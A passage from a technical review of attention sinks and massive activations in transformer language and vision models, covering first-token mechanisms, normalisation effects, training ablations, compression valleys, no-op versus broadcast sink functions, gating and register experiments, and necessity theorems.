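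At the first position, the amplifier responds to nearly every token, although an amplifier that responds to one direction should respond to few. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* reports a test that placed each token in a model's vocabulary at the first position. In Llama 2 7B, 31,887 of the 32,000 tokens developed massive activations there, and the share was above 98% in all seven models tested. Most of the exceptions were rare characters from scripts with little training data, whose vectors had hardly changed since the start of training. Tokens that developed massive activations at the first position rarely did so at later positions.

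The explanation again starts from the causal mask. Because the first token attends only to itself, the softmax has no influence on the result, and the whole attention block reduces to multiplication by a fixed matrix:

$$\mathrm{Attention}(\tilde h_1) = \tilde h_1 W_{VO}, \qquad W_{VO} = \sum_h W_V^{(h)} W_O^{(h)}$$

where $W_V^{(h)}$ and $W_O^{(h)}$ are the value and output matrices of head $h$. Later tokens receive mixtures that depend on the text, but the first token goes through the same transformation in every input. Training can therefore shape this transformation so that it pushes the first token towards the trigger direction. A fixed matrix doesn't guarantee that by itself, because it generally sends different vectors to different places. The vocabulary test shows that the learned weights do it for almost every token.

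Full stops and line breaks can reach the same state in a different way. In several early-layer heads, these tokens attend mostly to themselves, whatever came before, which puts them in nearly the same situation as the first token. This agrees with the experiment by Kiya and colleagues, in which position 16 became a second sink once it could attend only to itself.

### What normalisation leaves for attention to read

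A value of 2,500 in the residual stream does not reach the attention heads in that form. In most current language models, each block first normalises the vector at every position, usually with a function called RMSNorm. Leaving out its learned scales,

$$\mathrm{RMSNorm}(h) = \sqrt{d}\,\frac{h}{\lVert h\rVert}$$

where $\lVert h\rVert$ is the length of the vector. No channel can exceed $\sqrt{d}$ afterwards, which is 64 in Llama 2 7B. But all channels share the same divisor, so one enormous channel makes all the ordinary ones tiny.

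In a toy model with four channels, the early block adds 2,000 to channel 1 and 1,000 to channel 2 at each of two tokens, A and B.

| Vector | Channel 1 | Channel 2 | Channel 3 | Channel 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A before the early block | 1 | −1 | 1 | −2 |
| B before the early block | −2 | 1 | −3 | 1 |
| A before, normalised | 0.76 | −0.76 | 0.76 | −1.51 |
| B before, normalised | −1.03 | 0.52 | −1.55 | 0.52 |
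| A after the early block | 2,001 | 999 | 1 | −2 |
| B after the early block | 1,998 | 1,001 | −3 | 1 |
| A after, normalised | 1.789 | 0.893 | 0.001 | −0.002 |
| B after, normalised | 1.788 | 0.896 | −0.003 | 0.001 |

The two tokens' vectors initially point in roughly opposite directions, with a cosine of −0.78. After the early block and the normalisation, they point in almost the same direction, with a cosine above 0.9999. In channel 3, the difference between the normalised vectors shrinks from about 2.3 to about 0.004.

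Queries, keys and values are all linear functions of the normalised vector, so they are now almost the same at both positions. In a real model, normalisation erases less of the difference between A and B, because thousands of small channels add up. If the two largest channels hold 2,557 and 1,507, and each of the other 4,094 has a magnitude of 0.5, the others together have a length of about 32, roughly 1% of the whole vector's length.

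Measurements agree with the example. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* reports that in Llama 2 7B, the vectors of tokens with massive activations differ before the early block but have pairwise cosine similarities approaching 1 after it. Shi and colleagues found that the first position's vector in Qwen3-4B was nearly identical across inputs from different tasks, even though the inputs did not all begin with the same token, since the model has no BOS token.

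This matters most for the hub question at punctuation, because a full stop can attend to the sentence before it, while the first token of a causal model has nothing from the rest of the text to pass on. Once the full stop has massive activations, the heads in the middle layers read little of what it may have collected. That content may remain in the residual stream. In the example, channels 3 and 4 still hold 1 and −2 for token A, and the last layers could read them again after the late block has cancelled the large values.

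A nearly constant vector also makes it easier for a head to form a sink. Its key is nearly the same in every text, so the head only has to learn queries that match this key better than they match ordinary keys. Only heads that learn this have a sink at that position, and they give it a high score whatever the text contains. In LLaMA2-7B, Sun and colleagues saw attention concentrate on the two affected tokens from layer 3 onward, immediately after the massive activations appear.

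### Removing massive activations from trained models

If sinks depend on massive activations, removing the activations should remove the sinks. Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* by deleting what the first layer's feed-forward block adds at the BOS token in LLaMA3 8B. The BOS vector, normally about 100 times longer than the others, stayed within twice their length, and no layer had a sink. Mao and colleagues changed only the trigger channel of the first token in LLaMA-3.2-1B. The massive activations disappeared, and the share of attention the token received in the next layer fell from 89% to 46%.

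In *Transient Reserves, Sink Dampers, and the Failure of Eigenvalue Reasoning*, Li (2026) held the three largest channels at zero or at their median throughout the network in three models and measured the average attention to the BOS token. It fell from 67.5% to 4.9% in Llama-3-8B, but barely changed in GPT-2 (54.7% to 55.0%) and rose in Pythia-410M (64.0% to 71.3%). The intervention badly damaged the predictions of all three models, but the sinks in GPT-2 and Pythia survived.

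Li attributes the difference to architecture. Llama uses RMSNorm and applies rotary position encoding to all of each query and key, whereas the other two models use the older LayerNorm. A comparison of three models that differ in many ways cannot establish this, and Li used only eight texts. Ran-Milo and colleagues also found that removing three extreme channels from GPT-2's key matrices weakened its sink but did not eliminate it, so a large part of the sink has another source, at least in GPT-2.

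Chen, Lin and Yao (2026) point out in *Attention Sinks Induce Gradient Sinks* that these interventions also share a weakness. Removing a massive activation changes the vector's direction as well as its length, and attention after normalisation depends on direction. The sink may then disappear because the model has lost the constant direction its heads had learned to match. A model that had never had massive activations might have learned to match a different direction.

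### Separating the two during training

The better test is to train models that cannot easily form massive activations and see whether they still develop sinks. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* reports this test on Llama-style models with 7 billion parameters, each trained from scratch, most of them on 100 billion tokens. In the table, the sink ratio is the share of heads with a sink anywhere in the first half of a 64-token text, at the usual threshold of 0.3, and the peak is the largest activation.

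| Training condition | Perplexity | Sink ratio | Peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard design | 10.1 | 46.0% | 3,818 |
| Sandwich normalisation | 9.8 | 44.7% | 520 |
| Sandwich normalisation, query–key variant | 10.0 | 42.0% | 92 |
| DynamicTanh | 10.0 | 61.0% | 153 |
| Linear feed-forward block | 12.5 | 58.9% | 688 |
| Attention in place of feed-forward blocks | 10.8 | 73.9% | 637 |
| No weight decay | 10.4 | 33.8% | 12,275 |
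| 32 dimensions per head instead of 128 | 10.5 | 27.9% | 829 |
| 8 dimensions per head instead of 128 | 11.3 | 4.1% | 291 |
| Loss only on positions 1,024 to 4,096 | 10.1 | 13.0% | 38,470 |

Sandwich normalisation adds a second normalisation at the end of each block, which limits how much the block can write to the residual stream. It cut the peak activation by 86%, from 3,818 to 520, and left the sink ratio almost unchanged. A peak of 520 is still large, and only the query–key variant, at 92, falls below the threshold of 100 that Sun and colleagues used. But if sinks depended on massive activations, the sink ratio should have fallen by more than four percentage points when the peak fell from 3,818 to 92.

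DynamicTanh replaces normalisation with a function that squashes each channel separately. One huge channel can then no longer shrink the others, so it can't turn a large vector into a sparse, constant one. The peak activation fell to 153, yet the sink ratio rose to 61%. The first token was still the sink, so its key must have become recognisable in some other way.

Massive activations can also grow without an increase in sinks. Training without weight decay more than tripled the peak activation, while the sink ratio fell. Ignoring prediction errors on the first 1,023 positions during training produced ten times the usual peak and fewer than a third of the usual sinks. This second result needs some caution because the researchers measured sinks on 64-token texts, and these models had never been trained to predict anything that early in a text.

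Head size strongly affected sinks. As the researchers increased it from 8 to 128 dimensions, the sink ratio rose at every step. This remained true when they reduced the number of heads to keep the total size constant, with the ratio rising from 11.0% for 512 heads of 8 dimensions to 52.1% for 16 heads of 256 dimensions. They suggest that a larger head has more room to keep the sink's key apart from ordinary keys, so it can give the sink a much higher score.

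Some changes reduce sinks and massive activations together. When the researchers gated each channel of the attention output based on the current input, the sink ratio fell to 4.5% and the peak activation to 202. *Attention Sinks as Spectral Spikes* (2026) reports a similar joint effect in Pythia-410M, where gating lowered the largest value from 643 to 157. Both could fall together because one causes the other or because they share a cause, so this result does not count against the separation.

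Massive activations and sinks can therefore occur separately, and models that lack one or the other predict text about as well as the standard design. Some recent work, such as *Understanding the Importance of Massive Activations through Adversarial Robustness* (2026), still describes sinks as a consequence of massive activations. This reasonably describes how a trained Llama model computes its sink, but it isn't true of transformers in general.

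### Why training makes the values so large

Normalisation raises a further puzzle. Once a vector is nearly constant after normalisation, making it ten times longer changes almost nothing that attention reads, so the forward computation gives little reason for such extreme values. Chen and colleagues look for the reason in the backward pass, the stage of training that works out how each number in the network should change. These instructions are called gradients, and attention weights route them too. The gradient for the value vector at a sink position $s$ is

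$$\nabla_{v_s} = \sum_{t\ge s} A_{ts}\, g_t$$

where $A_{ts}$ is the attention that position $t$ gives to the sink and $g_t$ is the gradient of the head's output at $t$. If 1,000 later positions each give the sink half of their attention, and their gradients agree, the sink accumulates 500 times the gradient of a single position. In the models that Chen and colleagues measured, the gradient at the first token was typically 10 to 100 times the average for other early tokens.

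In the backward pass, RMSNorm divides the gradient by roughly the size of its input vector. A large vector at the sink therefore weakens the gradient concentrated there before it reaches earlier layers. Chen and colleagues argue that training enlarges the activations for this reason, which would make massive activations a response to sinks rather than their cause, as is usually thought.

They tested this by reducing the gradients on the value path in another way. The massive activations shrank, but the sinks remained. The same happened in a control that changed only the backward pass, which is good evidence that gradients matter. This result does not explain why the large values fall in single channels. *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (2026) presents evidence from training runs that this concentration comes more from the optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into weight changes,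 than from the architecture.

### Compression valleys

Massive activations also affect measurements of the whole network. In the middle layers of many language models, the vectors at all positions, taken together, appear to collapse into very few directions, then spread out again near the final layer. Researchers call this a compression valley, and Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues showed that massive activations are enough to produce it.

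The measurement stacks the vectors of all positions into a matrix $X$, one row per position. A singular value decomposition then splits the matrix into independent directions. If $\sigma_j$ is the singular value for direction $j$, the share of the total squared length along that direction is $p_j$, and the entropy is

$$H(X) = -\sum_j p_j \log p_j, \qquad p_j = \frac{\sigma_j^2}{\sum_i \sigma_i^2}$$

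Entropy is high when many directions have similar shares and close to zero when one direction has nearly everything. Now let $M$ be the squared length of the BOS vector, $R$ the sum of the squared lengths of all the other vectors, and $c = M/R$. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues prove that the largest share is at least

$$p_1 \ge \frac{c+\alpha}{c+1}$$

where $\alpha$, between zero and one, measures how closely the other vectors line up with the BOS vector. Even if they don't line up at all, $p_1$ approaches one as $c$ grows.

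Suppose a text has a BOS vector of length 1,000 and 100 other vectors of length 10, all at right angles to one another. Then $M$ is 1,000,000, $R$ is 10,000 and $c$ is 100. The BOS direction has 99% of the total squared length, and the entropy is about 0.15 bits. Without the BOS row, the entropy is about 6.6 bits, the maximum for 100 vectors. The full matrix looks almost completely compressed, although 100 of its 101 rows are as varied as possible.

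In real models, the bound is close to the measured entropy wherever massive activations are present. Across six models, layer-to-layer changes in the length of the BOS vector correlated at −0.9 with changes in entropy and at 0.58 with changes in the share of heads with a sink. In the LLaMA3 8B experiment, deleting one feed-forward contribution at the BOS token kept the entropy between 0.4 and 0.5 bits, when it would normally have fallen to 0.02. The link to sinks is weaker, and Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues acknowledge that in some models the sinks persisted after the compression disappeared.

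They build on these results a broader theory in which attention mixes information widely across positions in roughly the first fifth of the layers. From there to about 85% of the depth, massive activations compress the representation and sinks limit further mixing. In the last layers, the vectors return to similar lengths and attention becomes more selective. They support this with the finding that simple classifiers work best on vectors from the middle layers, while next-token predictions keep improving until the end.

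The entropy result is not evidence that transformers have the limited-capacity store of global workspace theory, although a narrow middle stage between wide mixing and selective output resembles one. In a workspace, contents compete for limited room, and the selected content then reaches many processes. The direction that dominates the matrix in a compression valley is nearly the same for every input, so no content has won a competition for it. Information at the other positions also doesn't have to pass through that direction, since each position keeps its own full-width residual stream.

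The classifier results are more relevant because they concern what the vectors encode about the text. But a feature can be easy to read in the middle layers without having passed through a bottleneck. To show that a bottleneck exists, researchers would have to measure entropy without the rows that carry massive activations. If the entropy were still low, they would also have to show that the few remaining directions hold content that varies with the input, and that many later processes use this content.

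## Doing nothing and broadcasting as two functions of the same attention pattern

A position that draws most of a head's attention and holds massive activations can add either nothing or a large vector to the positions that attend to it. Fesser and colleagues treat these as two algorithms that look the same on an attention map. They derived ways to tell the two apart, trained small models to carry out each one, and looked for both in vision transformers. These transformers have no causal mask, so a sink in them could in principle collect content from the whole image before sending it on.

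Both hypotheses concern a single head and the positions that give most of their attention to a sink at position $s$. Under the no-op hypothesis, the head's output at these positions is negligible, so the residual stream passes through the attention block unchanged:

$$x_i^{\ell+1} \approx x_i^{\ell}$$

where $x_i^{\ell}$ is the vector at position $i$ in layer $\ell$. They call this an adaptive no-op, because the head still does its normal work at other positions.

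Under the broadcast hypothesis, many positions attend to a sink whose value vector carries meaningful information, and this vector dominates the update they receive:

$$x_i^{\ell+1} - x_i^{\ell} \approx A_{is}\,v_s$$

Here $A_{is}$ is the attention weight from position $i$ to the sink, and $v_s$ is the sink's value vector after the output matrix has mapped it to the residual stream. Every position that attends to the sink receives a multiple of the same vector.

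### What each hypothesis predicts

A no-op limits how long the sink's value vector can be. Suppose the relevant positions each give the sink at least $1-\epsilon$ of their attention, no value vector is longer than $V_{\max}$, and the head's output is no longer than $\delta$. The output at position $i$ has two parts:

$$o_i = A_{is}\,v_s + r_i, \qquad r_i = \sum_{j\neq s} A_{ij}\,v_j$$

The positions other than the sink share at most $\epsilon$ of the attention, so $r_i$ can't be longer than $\epsilon V_{\max}$. Since $A_{is}v_s = o_i - r_i$, the sink's contribution can't be longer than $\delta + \epsilon V_{\max}$. Dividing by the smallest possible attention weight gives

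$$\lVert v_s\rVert \le \frac{\delta + \epsilon V_{\max}}{1-\epsilon}$$

With $\epsilon = 0.05$, $\delta = 0.1$ and $V_{\max} = 5.5$, the norm of the sink's value can be at most about 0.39, or 7% of the maximum. It need not be exactly zero, because a small value can cancel the small contributions from other positions. As $\epsilon$ and $\delta$ approach zero, so does this bound, and in the limit only a zero value produces a no-op.

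The bound is informative only for strong sinks. If $\epsilon$ is 0.5, the sink may get as little as half of the attention, and the same numbers give a limit of 5.7. This is above $V_{\max}$, so the bound rules out nothing. Half of the attention could then go to a sink with an ordinary value and the other half to positions whose values cancel it.

A broadcast shows up in the updates of all positions taken together. Stack the outputs $o_i$ as the rows of a matrix $O$, and let $a_s$ be the column of attention weights that the positions give to the sink. Then

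$$O = a_s v_s^{\top} + R$$

where the rows of $R$ are the remainders $r_i$. If the sink's value is 5.5 long and $\epsilon$ is 0.05, the sink contributes at least 5.2 to each row and the remainder at most 0.28. Every row is therefore close to a multiple of $v_s$, and a matrix whose rows are all multiples of one vector has rank one.

In practice, matrices rarely have a rank of exactly one, so Fesser and colleagues measure the stable rank, which is the sum of the squared singular values divided by the square of the largest one. Singular values of 10, 1 and 1 give a stable rank of 1.02, while three equal values give 3.

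A shared update might seem to make all positions alike, but adding the same vector everywhere leaves the differences between them unchanged:

$$(x_i + v) - (x_j + v) = x_i - x_j$$

Suppose two positions hold (1, 0) and (0, 1), and a sink adds (3, 3) to both. They become (4, 3) and (3, 4), which still differ by (1, −1). Their cosine similarity rises from 0 to 0.96 because they now share a large component. But a shared vector can also lower the cosine. Adding (−3, 0) to (3, 1) and (3, −1) turns two similar vectors into opposite ones. In both cases, the spread of positions around their mean doesn't change, provided that they all attend equally to the sink.

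If the shared vector is large, though, the next normalisation shrinks the differences between positions, as it does when massive activations appear. A broadcast can therefore make positions harder for later heads to distinguish, even though it removes nothing from the residual stream.

### A task that requires doing nothing

Fesser and colleagues trained a single attention head on a task they call conditional damping to see whether it would learn the no-op solution. Each input consisted of 32 random vectors of 64 numbers. At each position, the head had to output zero if the vector had a positive dot product with a fixed direction, and the vector itself otherwise.

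In each trained model, one token's value shrank almost to zero, and the positions that needed no update attended to it. The head could in principle have produced zeros by spreading its attention so that ordinary values cancelled, but none of the models did this. The sink formed fastest when about half of the positions needed no update. It also formed, though less pronounced, when the target was a weakened copy of the input rather than zero.

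The head also has to recognise when to use the sink. In a simplified version of the calculation, the sink's score at position $i$ is

$$S_{is} = \frac{\lambda_i\,\sigma\,\gamma_s}{\sqrt{d_h}}$$

where $\lambda_i$ is the strength of the feature that calls for a no-op, $\sigma$ is how strongly the query and key matrices respond to it, $\gamma_s$ is the length of the sink's vector and $d_h$ is the size of the head. Training can raise the score by increasing either $\sigma$ or $\gamma_s$. In the toy models it increased $\sigma$: the product of the query and key matrices had one unusually large singular value, which was missing from a control model that never needed a no-op.

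Fesser and colleagues suggest that massive activations may serve to increase $\gamma_s$. But in models that normalise each vector before attention, a longer vector does not by itself produce a longer key. *Anatomy of Attention Sinks in Vision Transformers* reports a test in DINOv2, a vision transformer that Meta trained on unlabelled images. Swapping the directions of keys between sinks and other patches moved 99% of the attention, whereas swapping only their lengths changed it by less than 2%. Massive activations can still help by giving the sink a consistent direction, which is a different mechanism from increasing the score through length.

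For their interventions, Fesser and colleagues used a related task with a dedicated first token that was the same in every input. Some tokens had to pass through the block unchanged, which requires an attention update of zero. The rest had to become zero, which requires an update that cancels them. Tokens that needed no update put 99.3% of their attention on the first token, while those that had to be canceled put 1.2% on it. After multiplication by the output matrix, the first token's value vector had a length of 0.063, compared with an average of 7.87 for ordinary tokens.

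They then either changed the sink's value while keeping the attention weights fixed, or kept the values and redirected the attention. The table shows the mean squared error on the task and the typical size of the change in output.

| Change | Error | Output change where no update is needed | Output change elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.019 | 0 | 0 |
| Set the sink's value to zero | 0.019 | 0.008 | 0.001 |
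| Use the sink's value from another input | 0.019 | 0 | 0 |
| Use an ordinary value from another input | 0.500 | 0.979 | 0.081 |
| Redirect attention away from the sink | 0.144 | 0.500 | 0.081 |

Setting the sink's value to zero made no difference, because it was almost zero already. Replacing it with an ordinary value caused a large error, mostly at the positions that relied on the sink. Attention to the sink could therefore transmit a large update, and the small value kept that update small. Redirecting the attention away from the sink also caused errors, because positions that should have received nothing now received a mixture of ordinary values.

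### A task that requires sharing information

The broadcast task used a transformer with two layers and one head in each. In every input of 32 random vectors, the source $j^*$ was the one with the largest dot product with a fixed direction, so its position varied. Each position had to add a rotated copy of the source to its own vector:

$$y_i = x_i + R\,x_{j^*}$$

where $R$ is a fixed rotation. The model could not solve this with a constant update, because the source differs from input to input.

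In one trained model, the first layer did the broadcasting, and in the second layer each position attended mainly to itself. The value vectors at the source had a length of about 5.5, similar to those at other positions, and the first layer's update had a stable rank close to one, so both signatures of a broadcast were present. Fesser and colleagues intervened on a model in which both layers attended to the source, with an average of 93% of the attention in the first layer and 97% in the second. They wanted to find out which layer sent the content that the other positions needed.

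The most informative of these changes replaced the source's value with the one from a second input, the donor. If that value carries the shared content, each position should now add the donor's source to its own vector. The table therefore gives two errors for each change, one against the original target and one against the target with the donor's source.

| Change | Layer 1, original target | Layer 1, donor target | Layer 2, original target | Layer 2, donor target |
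|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.05 | 1.91 | 0.05 | 1.91 |
| Set the source's value to zero | 4.37 | 6.88 | 3.07 | 3.15 |
| Use the donor's source value | 0.10 | 1.87 | 1.95 | 0.23 |
| Use an ordinary value from the donor | 0.26 | 1.89 | 2.01 | 2.12 |
| Set an ordinary value to zero | 0.05 | 1.92 | 0.05 | 1.91 |

Using the donor's source value in layer 2 reduced the error against the donor target from 1.91 to 0.23. An ordinary value from the donor changed the output by about as much but moved it no closer to that target. What the recipients added therefore depended on the specific content that layer 2 delivered.

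Layer 1 shows why deletion is a poor test for content. Substituting the donor's value there had almost no effect, even though setting the source's value to zero did more damage than in layer 2. The model needed some value at that position, but not information about which vector to share. Deletion alone would have suggested that layer 1 was the main broadcast channel.

Fesser and colleagues describe a broadcast sink as a token that aggregates global information and redistributes it. In their task, however, the source shares its own vector, which was there from the start. Other positions can find the source because its key matches their queries, so it never has to collect anything from them. The experiment shows that training can produce a position that carries and delivers content, but leaves open whether training would also make it gather content, as a hub would need to.

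### Two kinds of sink in pretrained vision transformers

Fesser and colleagues next applied their two measurements to existing models. In the large and giant versions of DINOv2, and in a large OpenCLIP model, which learned by matching images to captions, the class token was the main sink in early layers. In deeper layers, the main sinks were patches. Sinks also appeared only in certain heads. In the large DINOv2 model, some heads had a sink in nearly 80% of images, while neighbouring heads never had one.

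The sinks in the giant model, DINOv2-G, fell into two clusters when plotted by the length of their values relative to ordinary values and by the stable rank of their updates. One cluster, in the early and middle layers, had values less than 0.2 times the ordinary length, as expected of no-ops. The other, in deeper layers, had values of ordinary length and updates of rank one, as expected of broadcasts. A large CLIP model from OpenAI showed a similar division.

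A version of DINOv2-G with four register tokens also had both kinds of sink. The registers received nearly all the attention that would otherwise have gone to patch or class-token sinks. Most register sinks had small values, while a smaller group had values of ordinary length and rank-one updates. The model seems to have used its registers mainly for doing nothing, although they were meant to hold global information.

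The clusters suggest that some sinks in pretrained models add a sizeable vector to many positions, but they don't show whether that vector varies with the image. The donor test could settle this, but Fesser and colleagues ran it only on their toy models. The sinks in the deeper cluster could therefore supply constant updates, broadcast content or do some of each.

Evidence from CLIP suggests that the vectors at sinks hardly depend on the image. In *What Do Visual Tokens Really Encode?*, Fan, Tong and colleagues (2026) studied LLaVA and similar models, which pass an image encoder's output to a language model. For each of 1,000 images, they averaged the vectors of the high-norm sinks in the last layer of the CLIP encoder. The averages for different images had cosine similarities above 0.99. LLaVA-1.5-7B's average benchmark score was 52.7 with these tokens and 52.8 when they were removed from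 the language model's input.

Neither result rules out the sinks carrying a small amount of content. Two vectors with a cosine of 0.99 can still differ by about 14% of their length. Removing the sinks after the encoder has finished shows only that the language model doesn't need to read them, because by then the other patches have received whatever the sinks sent. *Anatomy of Attention Sinks in Vision Transformers* partly addresses this by zeroing patch sinks inside CLIP while it processed an image. With two, four or eight sinks zeroed, CLIP's image classification accuracy stayed between 54.0% and 54.7%, compared with 54.2% normally.

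In models that process images and text together, heads can also switch from one sink to another. Fan and colleagues found that when they removed image tokens that served as sinks in the language model, the attention those tokens had received moved to sinks in the text. *Attention Sinks in VLMs Are Borrowed, Not Seen* (2026) reports the same shift, again with almost no change in the answers. This suggests that the image sinks served mainly as a place for excess attention to go, because a text sink should have been a poor replacement if they had been supplying information about the picture.

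Sinks in bidirectional models can still affect the output. Wu and Summa (2026), in *Attention Sinks in Diffusion Transformers*, studied Stable Diffusion 3, which generates an image by repeatedly removing noise from it. At each step, they blocked the most attended token in every head of one middle layer. Over 553 prompts, the images matched their descriptions as well as before, but blocking these tokens changed how the images looked about six times as much as blocking the same number of random tokens.

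These sinks clearly contribute something, but Wu and Summa's experiment can't show whether it was information about the particular image, because they removed or overwrote the contribution instead of exchanging it between prompts. Removing a constant that later layers depend on could also change an image's appearance.

### Giving each function its own mechanism

If no-ops and broadcasts are separate functions, an architecture that provides one of them directly should reduce the corresponding kind of sink. Fesser and colleagues tested this by making two changes to the architecture of large vision transformers, which they trained on ImageNet using LeJEPA, a method for learning from unlabelled images.

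One change was a gate, which multiplies each channel of the attention output by a number between zero and one. The gate depends on the vector at the receiving position, so a head's output can be turned off there without a sink. The other was a global pathway that pools all positions into a single vector, transforms it and sends it back to every position. The pathway is outside the token sequence, so it needs no sink. The researchers combined it with a penalty on the share of the attention update that is common to all positions, which encourages the model to use the pathway for shared information.

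The table gives the average number of sinks per image across 1,984 images from the ADE20K dataset. A head counted as having a sink if at least 90% of positions gave half or more of their attention to the same token. The sink counted as no-op-like if that token's value was at most 0.2 times the average for other tokens, and as broadcast-like if it was at least 0.5 times the average.

| Model | No-op-like | Broadcast-like | All sinks |
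|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.25 | 0.09 | 0.45 |
| Gating | 0.00 | 3.80 | 3.88 |
| Global pathway and penalty | 0.00 | 0.04 | 0.11 |
| Gating, global pathway and penalty | 0.03 | 0.53 | 0.63 |

Gating eliminated the no-op-like sinks, as predicted, but increased the broadcast-like ones from 0.09 to 3.80 per image. Adding the pathway and the penalty to the gated model reduced the broadcast-like sinks to 0.53 per image. The researchers interpret these results to mean that the gate replaces the no-op function of sinks and the pathway replaces their broadcast function.

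The first half of that reading depends on very few sinks. Each model had 368 heads in the examined layers, so the standard model had about one no-op-like sink for every four images. Under a stricter rule that required every position to give the token half of its attention, the standard model had only 0.02 no-op-like sinks per image, so gating had almost none to remove. Broadcast-like sinks still increased under this rule, from 0.02 per image in the standard model to 1.56 in the gated one.

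A more serious problem is that this count classifies sinks only by the length of their values and doesn't check the rank of the update. In a gated model, the gate acts after the head has combined the values, so the head can attend to a token with an ordinary value and then shut the gate, and nothing reaches the residual stream. The count would misclassify this no-op as a broadcast.

Something similar happens in language models. In *Abstention and Noise Filtering*, Wang (2026) trained models of 124 million parameters with and without a gate on each value vector. In the standard model, the first position received 6.0% of the attention and its value shrank to 0.42 times the ordinary length. With one type of gate, the position received 7.1% and its value stayed at ordinary length, but the gate suppressed it. Someone who measured the value only before the gate would have mistaken it for a broadcast.

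Researchers therefore need to measure the update after the gate to see what a sink delivers. *Attention Sinks as Spectral Spikes* does this for a language model with about a billion parameters. Its gate acts on the attention output, like the one in the vision experiment. Before the gate, the sink produced a strong pattern shared across positions. The gate reduced the raw energy of all patterns to about 5% of its original level. After a correction for the scale of each channel, the patterns most aligned with the sink kept 74% of their strength and those least aligned kept 95%. So the gate weakened the shared pattern more than the rest, but didn't remove it. Some of the 3.80 broadcast-like sinks in the vision model may therefore be real shared updates, but the count doesn't show how many.

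The evidence that the pathway takes over sharing also has weaknesses. Fesser and colleagues trained each of the four models only once and measured them halfway through the planned training. The models with the pathway also began with a much larger scale on the attention output, so they differed from the others in more than the pathway and the penalty.

The toy broadcast task separates the effects of the two changes better. Adding only the pathway made little difference, and layer 2 still gave the source about 70% of its attention. Adding the penalty as well reduced that share to below 1%. Deleting layer 2's attention update then had no effect, while deleting the pathway's contribution raised the error from 0.36 to 1.65. Replacing the pooled vector with the donor's reduced the error against the donor target from 1.64 to 0.37.

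In that model, every position received content specific to the input, although no token served as a sink. A network can evidently broadcast without a hub position, so it may have a shared channel even if its attention map shows no sinks. The experiment also shows that a model with a dedicated channel may not use it unless training discourages the alternative.

Fesser and colleagues also compared gating with register tokens, training each model three times. They scored how well a simple classifier could label the parts of an image from the patch vectors, on a scale from zero to one.

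| Model | ADE20K | Pascal VOC 2012 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.166 | 0.438 |
| Four registers | 0.187 | 0.499 |
| Gating | 0.186 | 0.480 |
| Gating and four registers | 0.200 | 0.522 |

Accuracy at classifying whole images stayed at about 69% in all cases. The gains from gating and registers are nearly additive, which suggests that they help in partly different ways. This doesn't show that one supplies no-ops and the other supports broadcasts, particularly since most of the register sinks in DINOv2-G had small values.

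### What value length and rank can miss

A short value vector doesn't guarantee a small update. If a head spreads its attention evenly over 100 patches with unrelated values of length 1, the values mostly cancel and the output is only about 0.1 long. A sink with a value of length 0.2 and 95% of the attention adds 0.19, nearly twice as much, yet the threshold would classify it as a no-op. The opposite error can occur when a value is long but lies in directions that the output matrix maps to nearly zero. Measuring the update where it enters the residual stream avoids both errors.

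Rank can also mislead, because an update can have rank one without any sink. This happens when every position attends evenly to the whole image, so all positions receive the same average of the values. That average varies with the image, so it may be a real broadcast of content. But each position collects it directly from all the others, so no single position acts as a hub.

Conversely, a head with several sinks can send shared updates whose combined rank is higher than one. *Attention Sinks* (Zhang, Khan and Papyan, 2025) describes a head with two sinks that attract different groups of tokens. The head's outputs cluster by the sink each token attended to, so each sink in effect tags its group, and the clusters persist in deeper layers. If two such groups are the same size and receive vectors of equal length at right angles, the stable rank is 2. A test that accepts only rank-one updates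 would miss this. The tags could also carry information, since a token's group can depend on the text.

A broadcast could also be too spread out to produce a sink. Suppose five heads, in one layer or in several, each give the same source 20% of their attention and write its content in the same way. Together they deliver as much as one head that gives the source 100%, but none of them reaches the 50% that Fesser and colleagues require. The sinks that Wu and Summa blocked in Stable Diffusion 3 received about 9.5% of the attention on average, yet blocking them still changed the images. Content could also travel in stages, from a source to a few tokens in one layer and from those tokens to the rest in the next.

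Donor swaps are the best remedy for most of these problems, because they test whether the content matters whatever the rank of the update. They can still miss a broadcast spread over several layers, since a swap in one layer may change little while the others send the original content. *Does the Workspace Do the Work?* (2026) proposes a stricter sequence of tests for a language model with a built-in broadcast channel. The first test switches the channel off, and the second replaces the source's message with one from a donor input. Later tests change the receivers' queries, to check whether they read the message, and deliver the same message to three different receivers. Pretrained vision transformers have no labelled channel or receivers, so researchers would first have to find the heads in later layers that read the sink's contribution.

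## Why an attention head needs a way to do nothing

A short value vector at a sink explains how a head can do nothing, but not why training would produce so many heads that need to. The usual explanation has four steps:

- Softmax weights sum to one, so a head has to distribute a full unit of attention at every position.
- Many heads are useful only for some inputs.
- When a head has nothing useful to add, a mixture of whatever tokens happen to be visible makes the model's predictions worse.
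- Training therefore favours a harmless place for the attention to go, such as a position whose value vector is close to zero.

Gu and colleagues eliminated most sinks by letting the attention weights sum to something other than one, which is good evidence that normalisation contributes to sinks. But a head whose weights must sum to one can still produce a small output without a sink. It could spread its attention so that ordinary value vectors cancel, or have short value vectors at every position. Whether it needs a sink depends on what else it has to do.

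### What the necessity theorems prove

Ran-Milo (2026), in *Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers*, proves that a softmax head must form an attention sink to solve one simple task. Each input starts with a BOS token and has a trigger token at a random position, and the other tokens have random content. The model must output the mean of all tokens so far, except BOS, at the trigger and zero at every other position. Ran-Milo scores a model by its largest error at any position in any input, so a low average error is not enough.

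An input of three tokens, BOS, $x$ and the trigger $t$, gives the idea of the proof for a single head:

1. The BOS token can attend only to itself, and the output there must be zero, so its value vector must be zero.
2. The output at $x$ is therefore the attention weight on $x$ times the value vector of $x$. This must also be zero, so either the weight or the value is zero.
3. The output at $t$ must be $(x+t)/2$. The head needs the content of $x$ for this, so the value of $x$ can't be zero.

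The weight on $x$ must therefore be zero, which means that all of the attention at $x$ goes to the BOS token.

The single-layer theorem extends this to longer inputs and small errors. For any tolerances $\epsilon$ and $\delta$, there is an error level so low that every model below it satisfies

$$A_{i1} \ge 1-\epsilon$$

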